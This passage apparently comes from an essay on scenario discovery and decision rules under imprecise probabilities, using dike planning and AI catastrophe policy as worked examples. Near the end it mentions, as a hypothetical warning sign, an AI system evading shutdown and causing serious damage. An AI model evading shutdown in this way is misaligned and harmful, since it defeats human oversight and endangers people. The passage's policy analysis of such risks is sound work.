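| Line | Futures above it | Density of the box | Coverage of the box |
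|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17 | 100% | 47% |
| 10% | 11 | 100% | 73% |
| 15% | 7 | 88% | 100% |
| 20% | 4 | 50% | 100% |

If the threshold for high risk is set at 5%, this box misses more than half of the high-risk futures. The threshold should depend on the decision, because cheaper measures break even at lower risks.

People may also care about more than one outcome. *Discovering plausible energy and economic futures under global change using multidimensional scenario discovery* argues that a single threshold on one measure can be a barrier when decision makers weigh their goals differently. It presents a method for grouping futures by several outcomes at once. For AI, those outcomes might include the benefits lost through delay as well as the risk of catastrophe.

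The choice of levels affects the results as much as the choice of line. With levels of 10%, 50% and 90%, the risk in each of the three awkward futures drops to 7.7%, which leaves the eight futures in the box as the only ones above the 10% line. With levels of 40%, 60% and 80%, 23 of the 27 futures are above it. A skeptic and a pessimist could therefore each choose levels that seem reasonable to them and get very different results from the same argument.

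As in the water studies, the share of futures above the line is not a probability. The 41% comes from weighting the three levels of each premise equally. If every value between 20% and 80% is weighted equally instead, the share rises to about 50%. If the lowest level of each premise gets 60% of the weight, the middle 30% and the highest 10%, and the premises are treated as independent, the share falls to about 8%.

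A well-known set of greenhouse gas emissions scenarios came without probabilities. Lempert reports that many users made up their own by counting scenarios or by treating them all as equally likely.

Most densities and coverages change with the weights too. Under the skeptical weights just described, the density of the first box, which only requires alignment difficulty to be at least 50%, falls from 56% to 19%. The density of the final box stays at 100% because every future in it is above the line. Someone who rejects the even grid can therefore still use that density, and it is the only one of the four she can use without first deciding how likely the different futures are.

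### Boxes and a curved boundary

The grid also hides a problem with the box's shape. A box sets a fixed minimum for each premise, but the true boundary is a curved surface. The risk exceeds 10% when the credences in the three premises multiply to more than about 10.5% (0.10 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.105), so the credence needed in alignment difficulty depends on the other two. It must be above roughly 16% if both are 80%, 42% if both are 50%, and 86% if both are 35%.

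This is a small problem with only three levels, but a larger one when the credences can take any value. Suppose each of the three credences can be anywhere from 20% to 80%, with all values weighted equally. The largest box that contains only high-risk futures requires a credence of at least 47% in every premise, and it covers a third of the high-risk futures. Raising the floor to 50% reduces coverage to a quarter, compared with 73% on the grid. A floor of 35% gives 75% coverage at a density of 89%, which is probably the better summary for most purposes.

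Risk can be high even outside the box with 50% floors. If Carlsmith raised alignment difficulty alone from 40% to 50%, his risk would go from 9.9% to 12.3%, yet he would still be outside that box because he gives disempowerment 40%. If any one of the three premises is below 10.5%, the risk is below 10% whatever the other two are. No floor or higher ceiling on a single premise settles whether the risk reaches 10%.

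On a logarithmic scale the boundary is flat, but it is tilted relative to the inputs, so a box still cannot follow it exactly. *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026) tested a similar case, a rectangle rotated by 45 degrees with some noise at its edges. PRIM used one box and reached 79% coverage and 80% density. Classification and regression trees (CART), which repeatedly split the data in two, needed three boxes and reached 70% coverage and 86% density. A variant that can make slanted cuts reached 80% coverage and 84% density, but it divided the rectangle into two regions with complicated borders.

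Slanted cuts make a result harder to explain. A limit such as "0.6 times economic growth minus 0.4 times the fuel price" means little to most people, and ter Horst and colleagues doubt that stakeholders could easily check it. Logistic regression, which the CEVE 421/521 course notes *Exploratory Modeling & Scenario Discovery* list as the more familiar option, assumes a straight boundary. It could fit the logarithms of the credences almost perfectly, but only because we multiply the credences to begin with.

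We already know that rule, so a patient reader with a calculator could find anything that scenario discovery reveals about the six-premise argument. The method still gives the reader a short summary to discuss. It would be more useful for a simulation with dozens of inputs, where nobody can work out the high-risk combinations from a formula.

### Reproducibility and newer algorithms

PRIM can also find a pattern that appears in its sample of runs only by chance. Bryant's software for scenario discovery includes two checks for this. One repeats the search on random samples of the data and counts how often the search selects each input. The other estimates whether a limit improves the box more than chance would.

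In the biofuel example, the EMA Workbench guide drew ten samples. Scarce biomass, costly backup supplies and unresponsive demand appeared in all ten, and the cost of making biofuel appeared in nine. But that cost did poorly on the second check, in which a small value means that chance is an unlikely explanation. Its value was 0.16. The guide dropped it, which reduced density from 77% to 72% and barely changed coverage. The two checks can thus disagree, so someone still has to decide whether an extra limit is worth keeping.

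PRIM always takes the cut that looks best at the moment, so it can get stuck with a box that no single cut improves even though a better box exists elsewhere. Kwakkel and Cunningham (2016) warn of this in *Improving scenario discovery by bagging random boxes*, where they ran PRIM many times on randomly chosen sets of inputs and combined the results. On three published cases, this version overfit less than ordinary PRIM and did better on new data.

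PRIM also optimizes only density, leaving the analyst to consider coverage and simplicity afterward. Kwakkel (2018), in *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery*, optimizes all three during the search, so the analyst can see more of the trade-offs before choosing.

Few of these improvements have spread. The one notable exception ter Horst and colleagues found is a better rule for choosing slices, which caught on because the most widely used software made it the default. They conclude that PRIM is still the algorithm of choice, though their comparison covered only two simple shapes. In the experiments in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015), users preferred more accurate scenarios. But researchers have no agreed measure of how easy a scenario is to understand, so they mostly count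 the limits and the boxes.

Resampling would add little to the 27-future example, because the grid already contains every combination of the chosen levels. A reader who doubts the result can instead test it by changing the levels or the high-risk threshold and counting again, which takes a few minutes.

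## Decision rules when probabilities are ranges

A decision-maker who knows which credences imply a high risk of catastrophe still needs a rule for choosing a policy. The usual rule is to choose the one with the highest expected value, the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If her credences are ranges, each policy has a range of expected values, and these ranges often overlap. She then needs a further rule, and the available rules can lead to different choices.

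A small example shows the differences. *Robustness & Deep Uncertainty*, a set of lecture notes for the university course CEVE 421/521, gives the net benefit of three dikes, in millions of dollars, under three amounts of sea-level rise.

| | Low rise | Medium rise | High rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low dike | 9 | 2 | −6 |
| Medium dike | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| High dike | −2 | 3 | 8 |

### Rules for a set of probabilities

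Suppose a town puts the chance of high rise, p, anywhere from 10% to 60%, and splits the remaining probability equally between low and medium rise. The expected benefit is then 5.5 − 11.5p for the low dike, 3.5 − 2.5p for the medium dike and 0.5 + 7.5p for the high dike. The low dike is best if p is below about 22%, the medium dike if p is between about 22% and 30%, and the high dike if p is above 30%.

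| | Expected benefit if p = 10% | Expected benefit if p = 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Low dike | 4.35 | −1.40 |
| Medium dike | 3.25 | 2.00 |
| High dike | 1.25 | 5.00 |

In the rules below, K is the credal set, E(a) is the expected value of option a under a probability assignment in K, and min and max are the lowest and highest values of E(a) across K.

| Rule | What it does | Result for the town |
|---|---|---|
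| Worst-case expected value | Choose the a with the largest min E(a) | Medium dike |
| Hurwicz | Choose the a with the largest w × min E(a) + (1 − w) × max E(a), where w is a chosen weight on the worst case | High dike if w is below 70%, medium dike if it is above |
| E-admissibility | Keep a if it has the highest E(a) under at least one assignment in K | Keeps all three |
| Maximality | Drop a if a single rival b has E(b) > E(a) under every assignment in K | Keeps all three |
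| Interval dominance | Drop a if some rival b has min E(b) > max E(a) | Keeps all three |

The worst-case rule comes from the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler. Leonid Hurwicz proposed a rule that weighs the best case against the worst, and it becomes the worst-case rule when w, the weight on the worst case, is 100%. These two rules score every option, so they always select one unless there is a tie. The other three only eliminate options and may leave more than one. E-admissibility comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi and maximality from the statistician Peter Walley.

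E-admissibility is the strictest of the three eliminating rules. Maximality keeps every option that E-admissibility keeps, and interval dominance keeps every option that maximality keeps. For example, suppose a second contractor offers the same medium dike for half a million dollars more. Its expected benefit runs from $1.5 million to $2.75 million, which overlaps with the cheaper version's $2 million to $3.25 million. Interval dominance therefore keeps the more expensive version, but maximality eliminates it because the cheaper one is better by half a million dollars whatever p is.

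Now suppose the cheaper contractor withdraws. The low dike beats the expensive medium dike when p is below about 28%, and the high dike beats it when p is above 25%. At every probability in the range, at least one of the other dikes is better, so E-admissibility eliminates the medium dike. Maximality keeps it, because neither of the others is better across the whole range. The worst-case rule selects it, because its lowest expected benefit, 1.5, is higher than that of either other dike. A cautious rule can therefore select a compromise that isn't the best option at any single probability in the range. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a fault or the purpose of being cautious.

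With only two options, E-admissibility and maximality always give the same answer. If the evidence narrowed the town's range to 40–60%, all five rules would select only the high dike.

### Rules for a set of futures

The remaining rules need no probabilities. Each takes a list of futures and the value U(a, s) of option a in future s.

| Rule | What it does |
|---|---|
| Minimax regret | Choose the a whose largest regret is smallest, where regret in s is the best available U(b, s) minus U(a, s) |
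| Satisficing | Choose the a that meets a set standard t in the largest share of futures: (number of futures with U(a, s) ≥ t) ÷ (number of futures) |
| Info-gap | Choose the a with the largest radius h such that U(a, s) ≥ t in every future within distance h of a best guess |

The largest regret is 14 for the low dike, 7 for the medium and 11 for the high, so minimax regret selects the medium dike. Under satisficing, the choice depends on the standard the town sets. If the town only wants to avoid a loss, the medium dike succeeds in all three futures and each of the others in two. If it wants a benefit of at least 5, the medium dike succeeds in none of the futures, and each of the others succeeds in one. An older rule, which treats all futures as equally likely, favors the high dike, with an average of 3. Another older rule, which looks only at the best case, favors the low dike. Each dike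 is therefore the best choice under some rule, even though everyone agrees on the numbers in the table.

Adding an option that the minimax regret rule rejects can change which of the other options it selects. Suppose an engineer proposes a huge sea barrier with net benefits of −10, −4 and 16. The barrier's largest regret is 19, so the rule does not select it. But its net benefit of 16 under high rise raises the medium dike's regret in that scenario from 7 to 15, and the rule now selects the high dike, with a largest regret of 11, instead of the medium dike.

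### How often the rules disagree in practice

Herman, Reed and colleagues (2015), in *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?*, tested whether such differences matter in a real water system by comparing ways of defining robustness for the Research Triangle, a region of North Carolina. According to Reed and Herman (2016), in *Problem framing challenges for water systems planning under change*, the region was moving from abundant water to scarcity, and its planners had to decide how high the risk of a shortage should be before they restricted demand. The 2015 study used two measures of regret and two of satisficing. The regret measures tended to agree, but overall the choice of method led to substantially different plans.

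Herman and colleagues also found that some common definitions ranked plans in ways planners would not want. They recommend satisficing on several goals at once, using standards that stakeholders have set carefully. They also advise analysts to search for plans instead of starting from a fixed list, and to find out which uncertainties matter instead of assuming they already know.

The most systematic comparison is *Robustness Metrics*, by McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018). They tested the measures on 72 plans for Adelaide's water supply in 125 futures, 19 ways of operating Lake Como in 28 futures, and 11 flood plans for the Waas, a hypothetical Dutch river, in 3,000 futures. For each pair of measures, they counted how often both ranked two plans in the same order. Some of their results are below.

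| Measures compared | Adelaide, supply | Como, flooding | Como, irrigation | Waas, damage | Waas, casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights and minimax regret | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% |
| Worst case and minimax regret | 46% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 89% |
| Worst case and equal weights | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Worst case and best case | 49% | 49% | 68% | 95% | 82% |
| Equal weights and peakedness | 9% | 45% | 24% | 40% | 47% |

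Peakedness unsurprisingly disagreed with almost every other measure, since it describes how a plan's results cluster and not how good they are. Agreement was mostly high among the measures that do track how good the results are. McPhail and colleagues explain the pattern by breaking each measure into three choices: whether to use raw performance, regret or success against a standard; which futures to consider; and how to combine the results into one number. The last choice mattered most. Measures also agree more when one plan beats another in nearly every future, because the choice of futures then hardly matters.

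Adelaide's figures for the worst-case rule were low because many of the 72 plans had a reliability of zero in their worst future, meaning that supply did not meet demand in any year. The rule therefore ranked those plans as equal, while the other measures distinguished between them. The same problem would arise in an analysis of AI catastrophe if the list of futures included one in which humanity dies out whatever governments do. Every policy would then have the same worst case, and the rule could not be used to choose among them.

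People often adopt minimax regret to avoid assigning probabilities, but in these cases it gives nearly the same rankings as equal weights, which treat every future as equally likely. The two rules can still differ, as they do for the dikes, and the pairwise results don't include the satisficing share.

Other comparisons differ on how much the choice of measure matters. McPhail and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Robert Lempert and Myles Collins in which maximizing expected value, taking precautions and minimizing regret led to similar choices, and several later studies in which the measure made a large difference. Kwakkel, Eker and Pruyt, in *How robust is a robust policy?* (2016), advise analysts to use several measures and to report a policy's average performance separately from its spread. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020) examine how the list of futures can also affect the result in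 *Impact of scenario selection on robustness*.

### The case for ranges and the case against

All the rules for credal sets assume that it can be reasonable to have a range of credences. The main argument for this is that evidence is sometimes too thin or too mixed to support one number. The philosopher Adam Elga illustrates the argument well, though he rejects its conclusion. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. How confident should you be that the next object will be toothpaste? Any exact figure, such as 54%, seems wrong, and a faster computer would not help. Philosophers such as James Joyce conclude that your opinion should be as imprecise as the evidence. The evidence for most of Carlsmith's premises seems more like the evidence about the bag than like the evidence about a coin toss.

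Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, replies that nobody has a good account of how a person with such opinions should act. He imagines two bets on some claim H, offered one right after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

Anyone who takes both bets gains $5 for certain. It can be reasonable to take only one, but it makes no sense to refuse both and get nothing. A person with a single credence in H never refuses both, because she finds A attractive if that credence is below 60% and B attractive if it is above 40%, and every number meets at least one of these conditions.

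Suppose instead that her credence is the range from 10% to 80%. E-admissibility and maximality allow her to refuse A, because some credences in the range make it a bad bet, and then to refuse B for the same reason. The worst-case rule, applied to one bet at a time, requires her to refuse both, because the lowest expected value is −$5 for A and −$7.50 for B. Governments tend to decide on laws one at a time, so an agency following this rule could reject two AI bills that together would have guaranteed an improvement.

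She could avoid the problem by betting as if her credence were the midpoint of her range, 45%. Elga thinks this defeats the purpose of using a range. If her evidence is too vague to justify a credence of exactly 45%, it is hard to see how it could justify paying exactly $45 for a ticket worth $100 if H is true.

The obvious reply is that she knows both bets are coming and should compare whole plans. Taking both yields $5 under every credence and refusing both yields nothing, so each of the rules eliminates refusing both. The worst-case rule now tells her to take both bets. But she may have trouble sticking to a plan. Suppose she refuses A because she intends to take only B. When B arrives, A is no longer available, and her rule, applied only to the choice in front of her, again permits her to refuse. Unlike a person with a single credence, she has to let her earlier choice constrain her later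 one to avoid refusing both, even though she has learned nothing about H in between.

That does not seem unreasonable to ask, though. People often treat a choice as part of a plan, as a government does when it adopts an adaptive plan with fixed triggers. Bradley and Steele (2014) argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler also thinks that Elga's argument falls short. Elga's case does show that the rules are unsafe if people apply them to successive decisions without looking ahead.

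### Edges, widening and paralysis

Another complaint is that the ends of the range are arbitrary. If no evidence supports exactly 40%, none supports a range of exactly 10% to 60% either. The worst-case and Hurwicz rules depend only on the extremes, so an arbitrary choice of endpoint can change the decision. If the town raised the bottom of its range from 10% to 21% and left the top alone, the worst-case rule would switch from the medium dike to the high one.

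Defenders of ranges can reply that a single credence is just as arbitrary as the edges of a range and can change the decision just as easily. The town would switch from the medium dike to the high one if it moved its best estimate from 29% to 31%. Someone who works with a range can at least check whether moving an edge changes the recommendation, and report it if so. This is a better reply than letting the edges be vague, which wouldn't help the town choose a dike.

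Ranges can also widen when people learn something, which philosophers call dilation. For example, someone might have a credence of 10–80% in a claim H and a credence of exactly 50% that an unrelated fair coin landed heads. A reliable friend who knows both facts then tells her that the coin landed heads if H is true and tails if H is false. Her credence in heads must now equal her credence in H, so it widens to 10–80%. If the friend had reported the opposite, it would have widened to 20–90%. She knew in advance that either report would make her credence in heads less precise.

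This can make information look harmful. Suppose she can bet on heads, winning $12 if she is right and losing $10 if she is wrong. Before hearing the report, she values the bet at $1 on average and would take it. After either report, she would refuse it under the worst-case rule, so by her present standards she should avoid hearing the report. A person with a single credence never expects free information to make her decisions worse.

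The defense of dilation is that the widening is correct. The coin was simply a fair coin until the report tied its outcome to H, a claim she knows little about. Each probability assignment in her set (which philosophers sometimes call a "credal committee") has been updated in the ordinary way, and the assignments now differ on heads because they already differed on H. That seems right as an account of her beliefs, but it is still odd that she would want to avoid the report, and this is a problem for the worst-case rule in particular.

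The most important objection for AI policy is paralysis. The three eliminating rules all kept every dike, and with a wider range or more disputed consequences they will often eliminate nothing. If the long-run effect of slowing AI development is positive under some admissible probabilities and negative under others, the rules permit both slowing it and speeding it up. Some philosophers go further and argue that people who want to do good impartially have no reason to prefer any action to any other. A July 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *subjective probabilities should be sharp*, summarizes Elga's paper and cites his conclusion as a reason not to worry about that argument, since the argument relies on imprecise probabilities.

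Insisting on a single credence guarantees an answer, but when the considerations are finely balanced, that answer may depend on whether someone wrote 49% or 51%. A person whose decision rule permits several options can still act, since she can pick any of them. Levi's own theory adds a second stage, in which the decision maker's values narrow down the surviving options. The town could keep all three dikes at the first stage and then choose the medium dike, which has the best worst case. But then the choice again depends on the edges of the range.

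### Does counting futures bring probabilities back?

RAND's researchers often recommend policies that do reasonably well across a wide range of futures, an approach that philosophers had largely ignored. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, examine it as a rule for choosing and not just as a way of setting out a problem. Thorstad is the same philosopher who gave the lowest estimate among Carlsmith's reviewers. The rule, robust satisficing, can apply to futures or to a credal set. Applied to a credal set, it gives each option the score

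V(a) = μ({assignments in K under which a has a satisfactory expected value})

where μ measures how large a part of K that is. The option with the highest score wins.

The rule is appealing because it answers a complaint about maximizing expected value. The philosopher John Broome advises policymakers facing climate change to make their best guesses at the probabilities and maximize expected value, but a policy that is best on those guesses may be disastrous on others that the evidence allows. Mogensen and Thorstad notice that the complaint also applies to most rules for credal sets. E-admissibility permits an option if it has the highest expected value on even one probability function in the set. The Hurwicz rule uses only an option's highest and lowest expected values across the set. If two tax policies do equally well at these extremes and one does far better under moderate assumptions,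 the Hurwicz rule ranks them equally. If the other policy were even slightly better at the extremes, the rule would rank it higher.

The objection that such rules let a few probabilities overrule many depends on how the probabilities are weighted. There are infinitely many between 20% and 60%, so saying that a policy does well on most of them requires some weighting. If the weights are themselves probabilities, the range reduces to a single probability, as the decision theorist Leonard Savage pointed out. For example, someone who treats every credence from 20% to 60% for alignment difficulty as equally likely to be the right one has, on average, a credence of 40%. Planners who weight the range this way are assuming a single probability after saying that none was justified.

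Mogensen and Thorstad offer a way to avoid treating the weights as probabilities. Weights count as probabilities only if exactly one of the possibilities they apply to is true. On Joyce's view, no member of the credal set is the correct one, because the imprecise state as a whole is the right response to the evidence. The weights then measure the size of a group of opinions, not the chance that an opinion is correct. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how persuasive this is, because planners usually describe the probabilities as "unknown," which suggests that a correct set of probabilities exists but we can't identify it.

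The defense does not work for futures, since exactly one future will happen. Ranking policies by the share of futures in which they succeed is the same as ranking them by expected value, with every future equally likely, each success worth 1 and each failure worth 0. Mogensen and Thorstad find it harder here to avoid the objection that the rule assumes probabilities without stating them, and the objection seems correct.

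A narrower version of the rule escapes the charge. If one policy succeeds in every future in which its rival succeeds, and in some others too, it does at least as well however anyone weights the futures. With a standard of avoiding a loss, the medium dike passes this test against both others. With a standard of 3, the medium dike succeeds under low and medium rise and the high dike succeeds under medium and high rise, so the town can't choose between them without deciding whether low or high rise deserves more weight. Planners who want to avoid probabilities can use this test when one policy passes it, but should admit that they need probabilities when neither does.

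### Why settle for satisfactory?

A decision rule can aim for robustness without settling for a good enough result. The operations researcher Martin Starr proposed choosing the option that is best under the largest share of probability assignments. He called this the domain criterion, though water planners now often use the term for the satisficing version. Mogensen and Thorstad compare the two rules to voting systems. Under Starr's rule, each probability assignment counts as one vote for the option that is best under it, as in an ordinary election, while under robust satisficing it counts as a vote for every acceptable option, as in approval voting.

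An advantage of approval voting is that similar options don't split the vote. Suppose each member of a committee votes for one option, and 60% favor combining a carbon tax with a subsidy while 40% favor the tax alone. The combination wins. But if it is replaced by two versions that differ only in the size of the subsidy, and its supporters divide evenly between them, the tax wins with 40% to 30% for each version. Analysts can divide any policy into as many versions as they like, so a voting rule is a poor guide if its result depends on how they do it. Under approval voting, members who approve of one version will usually approve of the other, so a version of the combination still wins.

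The argument requires a fixed standard for what counts as "satisfactory". If the word means having low regret, as it often does at RAND, adding a new option can change which existing options are satisfactory, just as the sea barrier changed the town's choice of dike. Lempert and his colleagues defend regret on the grounds that decision makers want to avoid choices that will look foolish in retrospect. Mogensen and Thorstad give this less weight and add that regret fits catastrophes badly. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the planet uninhabitable and we found out that nothing could have stopped it, regret in the technical sense would be zero, but it would still be a catastrophe.

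The drawback of a fixed standard is that it ignores everything except whether a policy passes. If the standard is a risk of extinction below 10%, a policy that lowers the risk from 40% to 11% gets no credit, while one that lowers it from 10.5% to 9.5% gets full credit. Few people would endorse that result. The rule also can't distinguish between two policies that both pass everywhere, so Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating robust satisficing as a requirement and choosing among the policies that meet it on other grounds. They also concede that approval voting may not be the best voting system, and some of the alternatives use no threshold.

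Nobody yet knows whether such methods lead to better long-run results, so the case for the rule depends on whether its principles are convincing.

### Starting from a best guess

Info-gap decision theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, also aims at a satisfactory result. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, in *What Makes A Good Decision?* (2011), propose it as a general standard of rational choice for when people can't meaningfully specify probabilities. The analyst begins with a best guess and asks how wrong it could be before each option stops being good enough.

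Suppose the town wants an expected benefit of at least 2, and let p be the uncertain chance of high rise. The medium dike meets the standard if p is at most 60%, the high dike if p is at least 20%, and the low dike if p is at most about 30%. If the best guess for p is 25%, the medium dike still meets the standard when that guess is off by up to 35 percentage points, while the other two allow an error of only about 5. If the best guess is 45%, the high dike allows an error of 25 points and the medium dike 15, while the low dike fails even if the guess is correct. The recommendation switches from the medium dike to the high dike when the best guess passes 40%.

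McPhail and colleagues leave info-gap out of their comparison. They consider it unsuitable for deep uncertainty because it measures robustness only near an expected future. The search moves outward from the best guess and stops at the first failure, however well an option does farther out. With a best guess of 25%, the high dike gets a low score because it fails just below 20%, even though it is satisfactory at every value from 20% to 100%. McPhail and colleagues also object that the method widens the uncertainty about every factor at the same rate.

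An engineer with a good estimate of the load on a bridge can sensibly search outward from that estimate. In the AI case, the best estimate is one of the main things in dispute. An analyst who starts from the superforecasters' 1% and one who starts from Kokotajlo's 65% could recommend opposite policies, and each would call their own recommendation robust.

### Wider sets for higher stakes

The rules so far treat a credal set as fixed, but people hold some ranges more confidently than others. The town might be fairly confident that p is between 30% and 40%, and very confident only that it is between 10% and 60%. Under confidence-based approaches, the town keeps both ranges and chooses between them according to the stakes. It can use the narrower range for a minor decision, but should use the wider one when a mistake would be very harmful.

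Under the worst-case rule, the narrow range favors the high dike, whose lowest expected benefit is 2.75 against the medium dike's 2.5, while the wide range favors the medium dike. Elga describes a related early rule by Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, which rates the reliability of each probability assignment and applies the worst-case test only to those that are reliable enough. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change similarly reports how confident it is in its findings as well as how likely an outcome is.

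This partly answers the complaint about arbitrary endpoints, because a person no longer has to pretend that one pair is correct. She still has to specify how much confidence is enough, and Elga's two bets remain a problem because Gärdenfors and Sahlin's rule can also permit refusing both.

AI catastrophe poses a particular problem for this approach because the stakes are so high that it calls for the widest set of credences anyone can defend, which may run from well below 1% to well above 50%. With a set that wide, an eliminating rule would probably permit nearly every policy. The worst-case rule would let the most pessimistic credences decide, unless the policy itself could cause a disaster. Someone who worries that halting AI would deprive us of the means to survive another catastrophe sees high stakes on both sides, and the worst case for a halt may then come from a different credence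 in the set than the worst case for carrying on.

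## Which policy conclusions survive in a worked comparison

The dike example showed that decision rules can lead to different choices even when everyone accepts the same numbers. A small model of AI policy helps separate the choices that depend on the rule from those that depend on the probability of catastrophe or the assumed costs. The model is illustrative, because nobody has measured what slowing AI development would cost or how much risk it would remove.

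### Three policies

Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units and has probability p if governments do nothing new. Let p range from 2% to 60%, roughly the range among the nine reviewers if we treat timelines and incentives as certain. A government has three options.

| Policy | Cost | Cut in p | Expected loss | Loss if p = 2% | Loss if p = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no action | 0 | None | 1,000p | 20 | 600 |
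| B: cheap safeguards | 1 | 30% | 1 + 700p | 15 | 421 |
| C: costly slowdown | 31 | 60% | 31 + 400p | 39 | 271 |

A more expensive policy is worth choosing when the extra risk it removes is worth more than its extra cost:

p > extra cost ÷ (1,000 × extra reduction)

B costs 1 unit more than A and removes 30% of the risk, so it is better than A when p is above 1/300 (about 0.33%). C costs 30 units more than B and removes another 30% of the original risk, so it is better than B when p is above 30/300 (10%).

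People who put p at 15% and 55% can therefore both support C, and people who put it at 0.5% and 9% can both support B. Four of the nine reviewers put p above the 10% line and five put it below. Carlsmith's credences give 9.9%, where B is better than C by only 0.3 units. The nine figures average about 21%, which favors C, but their median is Carlsmith's 9.9%, which narrowly favors B. A government that wanted to follow these reviewers would first have to decide how to combine their opinions.

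### Applying the rules

The table applies the rules from the previous section, with losses in place of benefits.

| Test | A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-admissibility | Never best | Best below 10% | Best above 10% | Keeps B and C |
| Maximality | Always worse than B | No rival always better | No rival always better | Keeps B and C |
| Interval dominance | 20 to 600 | 15 to 421 | 39 to 271 | Keeps all three |
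| Lowest possible loss | 20 | 15 | 39 | B |
| Highest possible loss | 600 | 421 | 271 | C |
| Largest regret | 329 | 150 | 24 | C |
| Highest p at which the loss is at most 100 | 10% | 14.1% | 17.3% | C |
| Highest p at which the loss is at most 30 | 3% | 4.1% | None | B |

B's loss is at least 5 units lower than A's at every probability in the range, so nobody who accepts the model's numbers has a reason to choose A. Interval dominance keeps A only because the two ranges of losses overlap.

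The worst-case and regret rules both select C, but only because the range for p extends as high as 60%. The worst-case rule is equivalent to assuming that p is 60%. When the choice is between B and C, minimax regret is equivalent to using the midpoint of the range, 31%, because each loss rises linearly with p. If the top of the range were 15%, the midpoint would be 8.5% and minimax regret would select B. A government that adopts minimax regret to avoid choosing a probability still has to decide whose estimates set the ends of the range.

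Under satisficing, the choice between B and C depends on the largest tolerable loss. Both policies lose 71 units when p is 10%. If the limit is higher than that, C stays within it over more of the range of p, and if it is lower, B does. Each policy stays within the limit at every probability up to some maximum, so reweighting the probabilities can't reverse the ranking.

### If the slowdown might backfire

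In every case so far, C cuts the risk by 60%. To be better than B, it has to cut the risk by more than 35% if p is 60%, 45% if p is 20%, and 60% if p is 10%.

Now suppose C's effect on the risk could be anything from a 60% cut to a 20% increase. Its highest possible loss becomes 31 + 1,200 × 0.6 = 751, and its largest regret becomes 751 − 421 = 330. B's figures are still 421 and 150, so B becomes the choice under both rules. Someone who treats all effects in this range as equally likely would expect C to cut the risk by 20%. B cuts it by 30% and C costs 31 times as much, so she would prefer B whatever p is.

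The worst-case rule selects C only if the slowdown is sure to cut the risk by at least 35%, while minimax regret requires a sure cut of only 10%. For example, if the smallest possible cut is 20%, C has a higher maximum loss than B (511 versus 421) but a lower maximum regret (90 versus 150).

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, distinguishes the danger of operating a powerful system, which builds up month by month, from the danger of each advance to a stronger one. A slowdown could increase the total risk because the world spends more months at each level of capability and still goes through the same advances. In general, the extra time reduces the total risk only if people use it to learn enough about safety.

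Gan works through a scenario based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to surpassing top human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe during that time. If safety research achieves nothing, a rule reserving minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Making companies do their AI research with older models raises it by 16.8 points.

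The effect of a slowdown depends heavily on its design. Gan compared several rules under ten sets of assumptions about safety research. The effect of a cap on monthly risk ranged from a 24-point rise in the chance of catastrophe to a 74-point fall. The minimum shares lowered the chance in all ten cases, by 15 to 71 points. A pause that moved computing power into safety research also lowered it in all ten, by 21 to 68 points. The smallest of these reductions, 15 and 21 points, cut the original 75% chance by 20% and 28%. If C were like either of these policies, minimax regret would select it and the worst-case rule would select B.

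Whether a pause helps also depends on when it begins. Three quarters of the danger in the scenario comes in the last three of the 18 months. With safety research at its usual level, a pause that begins after about month 16 does more harm than good, because a dangerous system is already running and little development remains that could be made safer by what researchers learn during the pause.

A rival can also turn a policy that reduces risk into one that increases it. In the companion scenario in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a second country is six months behind the leader and keeps racing. The risk cap and the older-model rule then make the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe but make a catastrophe more likely for the world as a whole. Both rules slow the leader mainly toward the end, when the follower can catch up at a high level of capability.

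All these figures come from assumed inputs, so they show that a slowdown could backfire but not how likely that is. A range that includes a 20% increase seems reasonable for an unspecified slowdown. That range is probably too pessimistic for a slowdown that moves resources into safety research early, at least if no rival is racing.

### Safeguards now, a slowdown if warnings appear

A government could also follow an adaptive plan, adopting B now and moving to C only if p proves to be above 10%. Suppose again that C is certain to cut the risk by 60%, and that starting it late adds d units of loss. If p is below 10%, the plan's loss is the same as B's and its regret is zero. If p is higher, its loss is d more than C's would have been. Its largest regret is therefore d, while C's is 24, so the adaptive plan is better on regret if d is less than 24.

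That allowance is small, equal to 2.4 percentage points of additional catastrophe risk. If p is 60%, C reduces the risk by 18 points more than B does, so the plan can lose only about 13% of that extra protection by starting late.

The plan also fails if no usable warning comes, because it then amounts to choosing B, which has a largest regret of 150. Even if delay adds no regret, when p is 60% a warning would need at least an 84% chance of arriving in time to keep the average regret below 24. False alarms do less harm, because if p is really 2%, a false alarm leads to the same regret of 24 as choosing C at the start, plus any regret the delay adds.

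A warning would probably not be that reliable. Nobody can measure p directly, and the forecasters in the adversarial collaboration expected the evidence due by 2030 to help little. A visible failure, such as an AI system evading shutdown and causing serious damage, might persuade people faster, but it would have to leave time to respond. The government would also need to know by then whether a slowdown works. Otherwise the adaptive plan has the same problem as C, with a possible regret of 330 plus the loss from delay.

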